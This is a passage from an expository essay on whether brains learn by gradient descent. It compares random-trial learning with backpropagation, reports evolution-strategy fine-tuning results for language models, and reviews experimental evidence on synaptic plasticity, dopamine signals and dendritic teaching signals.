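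Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved a stronger result, that a wide class of rules that improve performance over some period, even with setbacks, are mathematically equivalent to "natural" gradient descent. This form of gradient descent uses a matrix to weight distance more heavily in some directions than in others. With distance measured that way, the rule's step is in the direction that improves performance fastest.

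Under the theorem, a rule can count as natural gradient descent even if nearly all of its movement is perpendicular to the downhill direction. If ψ is the angle between the step and the downhill direction, the matrix must weight some directions at least (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|) times as heavily as others. That minimum ratio is about 123 for the two-weight example and about 600 trillion for a typical helpful random step among 100 trillion synapses.

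### What the argument leaves open

The correlation with the gradient can arise in many ways, including calculation through backpropagation and testing through random trials. *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (2025) proposes another, in which each synapse changes according to two signals that reach it by different pathways. Generic rules of this kind can simulate gradient learning if something keeps the circuit stable. According to a summary by the research institute IAIFI, gradient-like learning also evolved from scratch in the paper's simulations, although the evolutionary process never computed a gradient.

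The argument also does not identify the objective. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* points out that infinitely many objectives can share the same best set of weights, so one can "masquerade" as another. A single step is even less informative, because it improves every objective whose direction of steepest descent is less than 90 degrees from the step. For example, showing that a synaptic rule improves prediction does not show that evolution selected the rule for prediction.

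The argument does not apply to large jumps. A weight might sit in a shallow valley of the loss, with a deeper valley beyond a hill. The slope there may point away from the deeper valley, but a big enough jump over the hill still lowers the loss. Mutations with large effects can make such jumps. For large steps, Shoji and colleagues could only prove a result about a "discrete gradient", which need not be the gradient of any loss.

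### The cost of a single score

The simplest landscape for comparing the two methods is a round bowl in *N* dimensions, *L* = ½|*w* − *v*|², where *v* is the list of best weights. The gradient is *w* − *v*, so gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches the bottom in one step. A learner that relies on random trials does this instead:

1. It draws a random number for each weight, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Call the list ε.
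2. It nudges all the weights at once by a tiny multiple of ε and measures how much the loss changes. Divided by that multiple, the change is close to *g* · ε.
3. It undoes the nudge and moves the weights by −η(*g* · ε)ε, where η is the step size. If the nudge raised the loss, the weights move the opposite way.

The average step equals the gradient descent step, −η*g*. The random numbers for different weights are independent, so their products average out to zero.

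The trouble is the length of the step. To calculate it, choose the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one. The squared length of (*g* · ε)ε is then |*g*|² ε₁²(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_N²). For normally distributed random numbers, ε₁⁴ averages 3 and each of the other *N* − 1 products averages 1, which gives (*N* + 2)|*g*|². Gradient descent would give |*g*|². The expected loss after one trial is therefore

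*L* × [1 − 2η + (*N* + 2)η²]

The best step size is η = 1/(*N* + 2), and it removes a fraction 1/(*N* + 2) of the loss.

With 100 weights, each trial removes about 1 per cent of the loss. Halving the loss takes 71 trials and reducing it to 1 per cent of its starting value takes 468, which is slow but practical. With the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, halving the loss takes about 7 × 10¹³ trials, or 2.2 million years at one trial per second. At that rate, an 80-year life allows about 2.5 × 10⁹ trials, enough to remove 0.0025 per cent of the loss.

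Other versions of the method face the same problem. Raman and O'Leary consider a learner that keeps a random change if it helps and reverses it if it does harm. The average cosine between its step and the downhill direction is √(2/(π*N*)), or 0.08 for 100 weights and 0.00000008 for 10¹⁴. Poor alignment also forces a learner to take short steps. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* gives the best step length as the slope's steepness times the alignment, divided by the curvature in the direction of the step. In the bowl, this learner removes a fraction of the loss per trial equal to the square of its average alignment, about 0.64/*N*.

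Nudging the activity of units instead of their weights can work better, since a network has far fewer units than connections. Each synapse then changes according to the nudge its neuron received and the input the synapse was carrying at the time. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) shows that this gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient, and cites a 2003 analysis in which nudging units led to faster learning than nudging weights but slower learning than backpropagation. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports refinements that speed up learning by orders of magnitude and rival backpropagation in some settings. The improvement from nudging units would still not be enough for a whole brain. If the relevant number were its 100 billion neurons, a lifetime of trials in the bowl would remove about 2.5 per cent of the loss.

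### When few directions matter

The bowl is a harsh test because every direction in it matters equally. In a general landscape, the expected change in loss from one random trial is

−η|*g*|² + ½η²|*g*|²(Tr *H* + 2*k*)

*k* is the curvature along the gradient, and Tr *H*, the trace of the curvature matrix, is the total curvature over all directions. At the best step size, a gradient step achieves Tr *H*/*k* + 2 times as much as a random trial. In the bowl, this ratio is *N* + 2. But if a network has a billion weights and only ten directions are curved, all equally, the ratio is 12. The loss is flat in the other directions, so random movement along them does not raise it.

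Averaging several trials before moving also helps. With *n* trials per step, the expected gain is a fraction 1/(1 + (Tr *H*/*k* + 1)/*n*) of the gain from a gradient step. Thirty trials give 73 per cent of the full gain when ten equally curved directions matter, 23 per cent when a hundred do, and about 3 millionths of 1 per cent when a billion do.

### Evolution strategies in language models

Large language models provide a test of this reasoning. Engineers first pretrain these models by backpropagation on huge amounts of text, then fine-tune them on particular tasks. For tasks with a right answer, a standard fine-tuning method is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that still uses gradients. An evolution strategy uses random trials instead. It makes a population of "offspring", each a copy of the model with random noise added to every weight, and scores them on the task. It then discards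 the offspring and shifts the original model's weights by a weighted average of their noise, with positive coefficients for offspring that scored above average and negative coefficients for the rest.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy with a population of 30 to fine-tune seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more on models with a few million weights, which suggested that the method would be impractical for models with billions. The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The evolution strategy beat reinforcement learning on all seven models and usually needed less than a fifth as many scored answers to reach the same accuracy.

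Later comparisons were closer. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested two small models on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer model with 4 billion weights. After 300 steps, the evolution strategy was ahead on all four of their tasks, by between 1.5 and 5.2 percentage points. The results for Countdown show how much depends on the set-up:

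| Experiment | Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | not given | 56.4% | 53.0% |
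| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | not given | 37.6% | 15.2% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 20.5% | 74.5% | 78.6% |

On the same 1.5-billion-weight model, GRPO reached 14.8 per cent in one laboratory and 56.4 per cent in another. The evolution strategy's large early advantage was therefore probably due in part to a weak GRPO baseline. The two methods often seem to perform about equally well, which is remarkable because the evolution strategy never computes a gradient.

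In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made training with evolution strategies about a hundred times faster for large populations. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each offspring's noise from pairs of short random lists instead of drawing a separate number for every weight. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 35 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. A model with 14 billion weights improved from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 one. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that for weight matrices 4,096 units wide, the shortcut adds only 0.098 per cent to the random variation in each update.

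The method may work with even fewer than 30 offspring. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with only two offspring, once they stopped rescaling the scores to a standard spread. With two offspring, rescaling produces the same size of step for any difference in score, however slight.

### Why 30 offspring are enough

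Hoy and colleagues' model went from 20.5 to 75.1 per cent accuracy on Countdown in 100 steps of 30 offspring, or 3,000 trials. If all 4 billion weights had mattered equally, as in the bowl, 3,000 trials would have removed less than a millionth of the loss. The difference between accuracy and loss can't explain a gap this large, so only a small number of directions can have mattered.

Independent evidence supports this. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that a model could reach 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on one language task by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a fixed random mapping spread over all the weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks with changes to only 13 parameters. It also describes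 measurements in which a few directions accounted for most of the improvement in reward during fine-tuning.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, observed that the parent could keep improving even when all 30 offspring were worse than it for most of a training run. A method that kept only offspring better than their parent would have stalled.

Their explanation is that random nudges in many dimensions all have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every offspring's score by a similar amount. The remaining differences still show which directions are better. If the parent scores 80 and three offspring score 68, 70 and 72, all three are worse, but the parent should move toward the noise that gave 72 and away from the noise that gave 68. To check that such comparisons are reliable, Dailey and colleagues tried the same 300 random directions at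 nine sizes. Scores at large sizes mostly correlated with scores at small ones, even where every large nudge did harm.

Smaller nudges sometimes produced offspring better than the parent, but they slowed training because small irregularities in the scores hid the useful differences. Taking a scaled-down step in only the best offspring's direction also worked less well than averaging all 30.

Averaging cancels much of the useless movement, and the loss it still causes is proportional to Tr *H* divided by the population size. In the language-model experiments, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 offspring. At that size, the useless movement was still about 15,000 times as large as the useful movement, but it hardly affected performance.

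The useless movement does harm some abilities outside the task. Hoy and colleagues showed that most of it is a random walk, whose squared length should be α²*dT*/*n* for step size α, *d* weights, *T* steps and *n* offspring. With their settings, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after one task and 173 after four. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, while GRPO moved the weights by only 1.00 and 1.84. After the four tasks, the model trained by the evolution strategy had dropped from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent on a test of general knowledge, while the one trained by GRPO had risen to 78.3. However, the evolution strategy better preserved the ability to follow instructions. Abdi and colleagues found a clearer loss. Accuracy on an older commonsense task kept falling, by about 10 per cent in all, even after performance on the new task had stopped improving.

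All these models had already learned language by backpropagation. Sarkar and colleagues instead trained a small language model from random weights, using population sizes from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2 did far worse than the larger ones. The largest reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, lower than the 3.58 reached by a network of similar size trained by ordinary gradient descent, but it used about 180 times as much computing time. The two networks also had different designs, so the comparison isn't purely between training methods. Random trials can therefore build a language model without backpropagation, but this takes much more computation than refining one that is already trained.

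### Networks found by guessing

Gradient descent may be faster than random guessing without being better at finding weights that work on new data. In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested this with a method called guess-and-check. They drew all the weights of a small network at random, checked whether the network labelled every training example correctly, and started again if it didn't. The networks they eventually found did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. Many researchers have thought that gradient descent tends to find weights that work on new data, out of all the weights that fit the training examples. That can't explain the guess-and-check results, because those networks were found without following a gradient.

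The experiment had to be tiny because random guessing rarely finds a network that labels many images correctly. If random networks assigned one of two labels to each image by coin toss, only about one in 4 billion would label 32 images correctly. Real random networks favour simple patterns, which improves the odds, but guessing still could not find a network that fits tens of thousands of images. The result therefore leaves open whether gradient descent contributes something extra in large networks.

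*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the result to the network's design. With most random settings of its weights, a standard network computes a simple function, and a simple function that fits the training examples usually fits new ones too. The result did not reproduce in a network designed without this bias toward simple functions.

Theory has since shown that the answer depends on a network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for simplified networks, that guess-and-check generalises worse as layers get wider and better as more layers are added. Gradient descent is provably better in the wide case. *Deep lifts* (2026) is more optimistic, claiming in its subtitle that networks "can generalize even with the dumbest optimizer". If much of the useful prior comes from the architecture, a brain that inherited the right one could generalise well even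 with a crude learning rule.

### What a brain could learn this way

The calculations rule out one simple theory of the brain, in which random trials tune all 10¹⁴ synapses using a single signal of overall success, and most synapses matter about equally. They don't rule out random trials in a small circuit or for a task with few important directions. If learning a movement depended on 1,000 equally important directions, about 4,600 trials would remove 99 per cent of the error. At one trial per second, that would take a little over an hour.

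Random trials can quickly refine language models that have already learned a great deal, which suggests that few directions of weight change might matter after pretraining. An adult brain, or one with plenty of useful inherited wiring, could be in a similar position. A newborn's cortex is less likely to be in that position if it learns from scratch, as Byrnes believes. It would then need better information about its errors. Random trials that changed every synapse would also gradually erase old skills, unless the brain restricted them to the circuits involved or could repair the damage.

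More detailed feedback would also speed up trial-and-error learning. Raman and O'Leary compare a tennis player who gets only a mark out of ten for each serve with one who also knows which parts of the serve affected the mark. If separate signals guide separate groups of synapses, each group solves a smaller problem. Splitting a hundred weights into ten groups, each with its own score, would remove about 8 per cent of the error per trial instead of 1 per cent. This alone would still be too slow for a whole brain. With 1,000 signals, about as many as Byrnes proposes, a lifetime of trials at one per second would remove only 2.5 per cent of the loss in the bowl, and removing half would take about 28 lifetimes. Byrnes doesn't claim that the cortex learns by random trials, and an error signal that gives each neuron a direction of change would make most of those trials unnecessary. The section "What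 is known about how synapses change" discusses the evidence for such signals.

Raman and O'Leary add that extra neurons can speed up learning when a rule's alignment with the gradient doesn't weaken as the network grows. Random trials become less aligned with the gradient in larger networks, which counteracts this benefit. A larger brain therefore gains more from a rule that uses better information about each synapse's effect.

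Evolution also works by trial and error, but it searches among genomes rather than settings of individual synapses. One mutation in a wiring rule can shift millions of connections together, so evolution has far fewer directions to explore. It could find a better learning rule without itself solving the problem that the rule solves. As brains grew, such a rule's advantage over random trials would have grown too.

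## What is known about how synapses change

Nobody yet knows whether the brain adjusts each synapse using information about that synapse's effect on behaviour, or whether it has a single learning rule at all. Etter (2025) still describes the precise rule as unknown in *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey of brain-inspired AI. Experiments have found several kinds of synaptic change and several kinds of teaching signal. These could be parts of one scheme for improving behaviour, or separate mechanisms that evolution added one at a time.

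### Rules that use only local activity

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. The simplest version is

Δ*w* = η*xy*

where *x* is the activity of the sending neuron, *y* is the activity of the receiving neuron and η is a small step size. *Modeling somatic and dendritic spike mediated plasticity at the single neuron* describes the experiments that later supported the idea. Rapid stimulation produced a lasting increase in the strength of synapses in the hippocampus, and slow stimulation produced a lasting decrease.

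This formula has an obvious fault. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the synapse again, without limit. Oja's rule, a standard correction, adds a term that weakens the synapse as the receiving neuron becomes more active:

Δ*w* = η*y*(*x* − *yw*)

With a single input fixed at 1, *y* equals *w* and the change becomes η*w*(1 − *w*²), so the weight stops growing when it reaches 1. With many inputs, the weights settle on the direction in which the inputs vary most.

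Synaptic change also depends on timing. A synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. Neuroscientists call this spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In models, the effect usually shrinks exponentially as the gap between firings grows. With a typical time constant of 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61 per cent of the maximum change and one of 50 milliseconds produces 8 per cent.

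Some synapses in the hippocampus follow a different rule. According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a single long electrical event in a neuron's outer branches can strengthen inputs active seconds before or after it. The event doesn't have to be repeated, and the two neurons don't have to fire together. This kind of change could help an animal remember a place after one visit.

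Hebb's rule and spike-timing-dependent plasticity change synapses according to which neurons were active and when, without using information about whether the resulting behaviour was good. They can learn regularities in the input, but unlike backpropagation, they provide no direct way to adjust neurons deep inside a network to correct a mistake.

### Why backpropagation looks unbiological

Francis Crick wrote in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation, and most neuroscientists still think the brain can't run it the way computers do. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* and Etter's survey give much the same reasons for this view.

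One difficulty with backpropagation in the brain is that the weights carrying errors back must match the weights carrying signals forward. Suppose a neuron connects to an output neuron with a weight of 3, and the output is too high by 1. Each unit of activity in the first neuron adds 3 to the output, so backpropagation must send it an error of 3 × 1 = 3. A computer can look up the weight. In a brain, signals generally cross a synapse in one direction, so the error would have to return along a different fibre with its own synapses, and nothing obvious would keep their strength at 3.

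Another reason is that backpropagation works in two separate phases, but an animal can't stop perceiving while it corrects its synapses. The numbers backpropagation passes backward also mean something different from those it passes forward.

Backpropagation also requires coordination across the whole network, because the error for a neuron in an early layer depends on the final output and every layer in between. A synapse, however, can respond only to the chemicals and voltages around it.

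A network can learn even if its backward weights don't exactly match its forward ones. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors backward through fixed random weights, and the network still learned because its forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones. This method, feedback alignment, works for simple problems but needs much more data than backpropagation in deep networks. Etter describes a variant that performs nearly as well as backpropagation on ImageNet, though its backward weights share only the sign of the forward ones. A brain might therefore be able to learn with feedback connections that only roughly match its forward ones, but it would still need to keep errors separate from ordinary signals.

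### Errors in the outer branches

The shape of the cortex's most common neuron suggests how it might do that. A pyramidal neuron has two sets of dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Basal dendrites spread out near the cell body and receive much of the input that comes from the senses. Apical dendrites reach toward the surface of the brain, where many of the fibres from higher areas arrive. Konrad Kording proposed in 2001, and Blake Richards's team later developed, the idea that these neurons handle both streams at once:

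1. Input reaches the basal dendrites and makes the neuron fire, which carries the calculation forward.
2. Feedback about the result reaches the apical dendrites. It has limited influence on firing, because the apical dendrites are far from the cell body.
3. The feedback changes the electrical state of the apical dendrites, and that state determines whether the neuron's active synapses strengthen or weaken.

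This scheme relies on separation in space instead of time. The neuron can also pass the error on to other neurons by varying the pattern of its spikes. Simulated networks of such neurons have learned some of the tasks engineers use to test backpropagation.

Etter describes inhibitory neurons that could control the process. Somatostatin cells suppress the apical dendrites, and VIP cells suppress the somatostatin cells. A reward or a demand for attention can activate VIP cells, which would then briefly allow feedback to change the neuron's synapses.

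### Changing the activity first

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Song, Millidge and colleagues proposed prospective configuration, in which neurons first settle into the activity they should have had and synapses then change to make that activity more likely in future. This reverses the order in backpropagation, where the weights change first and better activity follows.

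In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the fish but hears nothing. It should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell.

A simplified network shows how the methods differ. An input of 1 represents the sight of the river. It feeds one hidden neuron, which feeds two output neurons, one predicting the sound and the other the smell. All three weights start at 1, so both predictions are 1. The sound prediction was too high, so backpropagation lowers the two weights that led to it. One of those weights also contributes to the smell prediction, which was correct.

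Prospective configuration works as follows:

1. The network fixes the output neurons at what actually happened, 0 for sound and 1 for smell.
2. The hidden neuron looks for the best compromise. The river suggests that its activity should be 1, the missing sound suggests 0 and the smell suggests 1. The value with the smallest total squared mismatch is their average, 2/3.
3. Each weight changes in proportion to the mismatch that remains at its far end, multiplied by the activity of the sending neuron. The weights from the river and to the sound fall, while the weight to the smell rises to make up for the less active hidden neuron.

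To compare the two methods, choose step sizes so that each one lowers the first weight to 0.8:

| | Predicted sound | Predicted smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| What happened | 0 | 1 |
| After one backpropagation step | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one prospective configuration step | 0.59 | 0.91 |

Prospective configuration corrects the mistake slightly more and does less than half the damage to the correct prediction. Song and colleagues found in simulations that it learned better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as learning from one example at a time or from little data. It also reproduced patterns observed in experiments on human and animal learning.

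The hidden neuron needs only signals from the neurons it connects with, which answers the objection about global coordination. Prospective configuration builds on an older theory, predictive coding, in which each layer of the brain predicts the activity of the layer below and adjusts itself to reduce its errors. Beren Millidge, one of the designers of prospective configuration, told Quanta Magazine that the main doubt about predictive coding is whether it is fast enough. The network has to go back and forth many times before it settles, and an animal facing a tiger can't wait for that. Prospective configuration is also hard to test, because better activity before any synapse has changed could result from attention or short-term memory.

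### Dopamine and prediction errors

Dopamine is the brain's best-studied teaching signal. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews the standard account, in which a burst of dopamine represents a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If an animal expects nothing after a tone and receives a drop of juice worth 1, the error is 1. If it corrects its expectation by a tenth of the error each time, the expectation rises to 0.1, 0.19 and about 0.27, while the error falls to 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. As the juice becomes predictable, the burst moves from the juice to the tone.

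This account made dopamine look like a single score broadcast across much of the brain. But recent experiments raise doubts about whether the signal is a prediction error, and they show that it differs from one region to another.

The most direct challenge came from *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, published in *Science* in 2022 by Huijeong Jeong and colleagues in Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory. They proposed that animals learn backward from rewards. A mouse would work out how often a tone came before the reward, compared with how often the tone occurs anyway, rather than how often a reward follows the tone. If one tone in ten leads to juice but nine out of ten drops of juice follow a tone, the forward probability is 10 per cent and the backward one is 90 per cent. In their model, ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. *Reward Prediction-Error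 Fidelity* (2026) adds that the model's memory of earlier events fades at a rate that depends on the usual time between rewards.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues from the same laboratory tested a consequence of this. They trained thirsty mice to associate a quarter-second tone with sugar water. The tone came about 60 seconds after the previous reward for 19 mice and 600 seconds after it for another 19. Mice with short gaps took an average of 94 trials to start licking in response to the tone, excluding two that never learned, while those with long gaps took 8.8. Both groups therefore needed about an hour and a half of training, even though the short-gap group had ten times as many trials. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials with short gaps and 3.6 with long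 ones, in smaller groups of five and seven mice. The time between electric shocks had the same effect on how quickly mice learned to fear a cue.

These results are strong evidence against models in which an animal learns a fixed amount from every pairing of cue and reward. They are weaker evidence against the idea that animals learn from prediction errors, because the standard theory leaves the size of each correction as a free parameter. A defender of the theory could let that size grow with the time between rewards, although the theory doesn't explain why it should.

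Researchers disagree about other evidence. According to *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), Qian and colleagues taught animals that a cue predicted reward, then made the cue less informative by adding rewards. The learned response weakened more when the added rewards came without warning than when a different cue signaled them. They took this as evidence for forward prediction. The 2026 paper argues that the animals may have treated the two cues as equivalent, so every signaled reward still seemed to follow the original cue.

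Dopamine also responds to errors in predictions that don't involve reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting which neutral cue would follow another. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons while rats learned. The rats learned which events followed the cues, but the cues did not become valuable to them, as they would have if the dopamine had acted as a standard reward prediction error.

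### A signal for repeating actions

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2025) reports a dopamine signal that seems to ignore reward. The signal, called an action prediction error, is the difference between the action an animal takes and the action predicted from its past behaviour in that situation. If a mouse goes left when its past behaviour gave that choice a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.5; if the probability was 0.9, the error is 0.1. Learning from this signal makes an animal repeat its actions, whether or not they are rewarded.

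Each mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of tones. It then had to choose the port on one side if the tones were mostly low and the port on the other if they were mostly high. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, near the back, and in the ventral striatum, at the lower front. Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded to rewards roughly as the standard theory predicts. Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site.

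Several results suggest that the signal in the tail depends on how predictable the movement is:

- It shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning did not explain the decline.
- It was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had last made for the same sound.
- It grew again in six mice when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise.
- Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on it.

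The researchers also destroyed the dopamine neurons supplying the tail in nine mice, which then learned more slowly than five control mice and never became as accurate. Triggering dopamine in the tail at the moment of choice gradually biased mice toward that choice, but triggering it when the outcome arrived did not.

A computer model showed how the two signals could work together. A learner that used only action prediction errors never improved, because it kept repeating its random choices. One that used only reward errors learned the task, and one that used both learned it faster. Once rewards had pushed the learner toward the right choices, repetition made those choices more stable. The results in mice fitted this pattern. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect until the mice were choosing correctly about 65 per cent of the time.

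This bears on whether the brain uses one scheme or a patchwork, because one of the two teaching signals here helps only when combined with the other. The tail of the striatum may also do more than this. Other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to threats such as puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw the same responses in their mice. They suggest that different groups of dopamine neurons may carry the threat signal and the teaching signal.

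### Teaching signals for individual neurons

Even several dopamine signals leave most of the credit assignment problem unsolved, because each one reaches many neurons. Backpropagation gives every neuron its own error. To find such errors in a brain, researchers have to know which neurons should become more active and which less, and they don't know this for ordinary behaviour.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, got around this by deciding themselves how each neuron would affect the task. The work was first a preprint and, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In each of six mice, they picked eight or ten pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, a region near the back of the brain, and divided them at random into two equal groups. Activity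 in the "plus" group turned a striped pattern on a screen toward a target angle, and activity in the "minus" group turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received sugar water. The researchers set the target so that, at first, the mouse's ordinary brain activity reached it about half the time.

The mice improved over two weeks, mainly by reducing the activity of the minus neurons. During this time, a microscope recorded activity near each neuron's cell body and in the dendrite farther up, close to the apical branches. Activity in the two places usually rose together, but the dendrite's signal was sometimes larger or smaller than expected from the cell body's. The researchers used this difference as a measure of the dendrite's separate input.

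In all six mice, the dendrites of plus neurons were relatively more active when the pattern was turning toward the target, and those of minus neurons were relatively more active when it was turning away. A single signal broadcast to the whole area can't explain this difference, because the two groups were intermingled in the same patch of cortex and the signal should have affected both in the same way.

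The researchers then used light to activate inhibitory neurons in the top layer of the cortex, which suppress the apical dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared and the mice did not learn properly. This is the best evidence so far that the cortex has neuron-specific teaching signals, but it isn't conclusive, because the inhibition also made the neurons less active overall. The researchers recalibrated the task to allow for that, but learning could still have failed for a reason other than the loss of a teaching signal.

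The signals were also weak. A computer could use the dendritic differences just before a trial ended to tell successful trials from failures 57 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. After the outcome, it was right 63 per cent of the time. The signals also differed somewhat from those backpropagation would send, because they followed changes in the error instead of its size. Francioni and colleagues say this might fit target propagation, a method that gives each neuron a target activity instead of an error. They don't yet know where the signals come from or whether they pass from one level of the cortex to the next.

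If the cortex does have such signals, even noisy ones, it avoids the worst of the slowness in trial-and-error tuning.

### Different rules within one neuron

An experiment published in *Science* in April 2025 suggests that the synapses these teaching signals act on don't all follow one common rule. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) watched individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice as the animals learned. The mice had two weeks to learn to press a lever when they heard a tone (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). One fluorescent sensor showed when a synapse received a chemical signal, and another showed when the neuron was active.

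Synapses on basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they had been active when the neuron fired, as Hebb's rule predicts. Those on apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they had been active at the same time as their neighbours, so clusters of nearby synapses grew stronger together. When the researchers prevented some neurons from firing, strengthening declined on the basal dendrites but continued on the apical ones.

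The most persuasive evidence is the effect of blocking the neurons, which separates two rules that might otherwise have looked like one rule with different settings. Takaki Komiyama, who led the work, said in Neuroscience News' *Synapses Use Multiple Learning Rules to Encode New Information* that neurons perform distinct computations in different compartments. But the evidence comes from one type of neuron in one brain area, and the rules are statistical. They predict which synapses are more likely to strengthen, not how much they will strengthen.

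Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) found in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* that when mice learned to fear a sound, the response to it increased in the apical but not the basal dendrites of neurons in the auditory cortex. The two compartments can therefore change separately, but the study did not identify the learning rule in either one.

In the cerebellum, large output neurons receive error signals through connections called climbing fibres. The usual view is that these signals weaken whichever other inputs were active. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* (2019) discusses a rival proposal, a biological version of learning by random trials, in which a synapse weakens only if a random disturbance coincides with its activity and an error follows. The review finds that existing data on eye movements don't support this proposal,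 but researchers still disagree about the rule, even in a circuit with such an orderly layout.

### What computer searches find

Theorists used to invent plasticity rules by hand and check whether a simulated network behaved well. Some now let a computer search for rules, which shows how many would work. In *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* (2025), Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues used an evolution strategy to find rules for simulated networks of spiking neurons, and several different rules produced identical behaviour. But the method found only one rule at a time and began to fail as the rules became more complex.

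The June 2025 preprint *Memory by a thousand rules* (Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues, 2025) searched for learning rules in networks of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. Such a network has four kinds of connection, each of which can have its own rule. The search produced thousands of sets of four rules, chosen only because they kept the network's activity stable. Even so, simple kinds of memory, such as responding differently to something new, appeared in nearly all the networks. Most of the rules were unstable on their own. These results show that selecting for one property can also produce another, and that a rule may make sense only in combination with others.

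*Discovering heterogeneous synaptic plasticity rules via large-scale neural evolution* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) used a more realistic network, a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with 17 types of neuron and therefore 289 possible types of connection. Each rule combined up to 25 terms, such as the sending neuron's spikes, a fading record of recent activity, or that record multiplied by a reward signal. Every type of connection in a given network used the same terms but had its own coefficients, so a rule could have more than 2,600 adjustable numbers.

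The task was to detect when an image changed. A population of 4,000 rules evolved for 150 generations, selected both for doing the task well and for keeping the network's activity similar to a real mouse's. The researchers kept 70 of the final rules. Nearly half of these had the same simple form, in which a synapse changes whenever the sending neuron fires, regardless of what the receiving neuron does or whether a reward arrives. They averaged about 65 per cent correct. The best rule combined five terms, including one for reward, and reached about 72 per cent. Mice score about 60 per cent on one version of the task and 73 per cent on the other.

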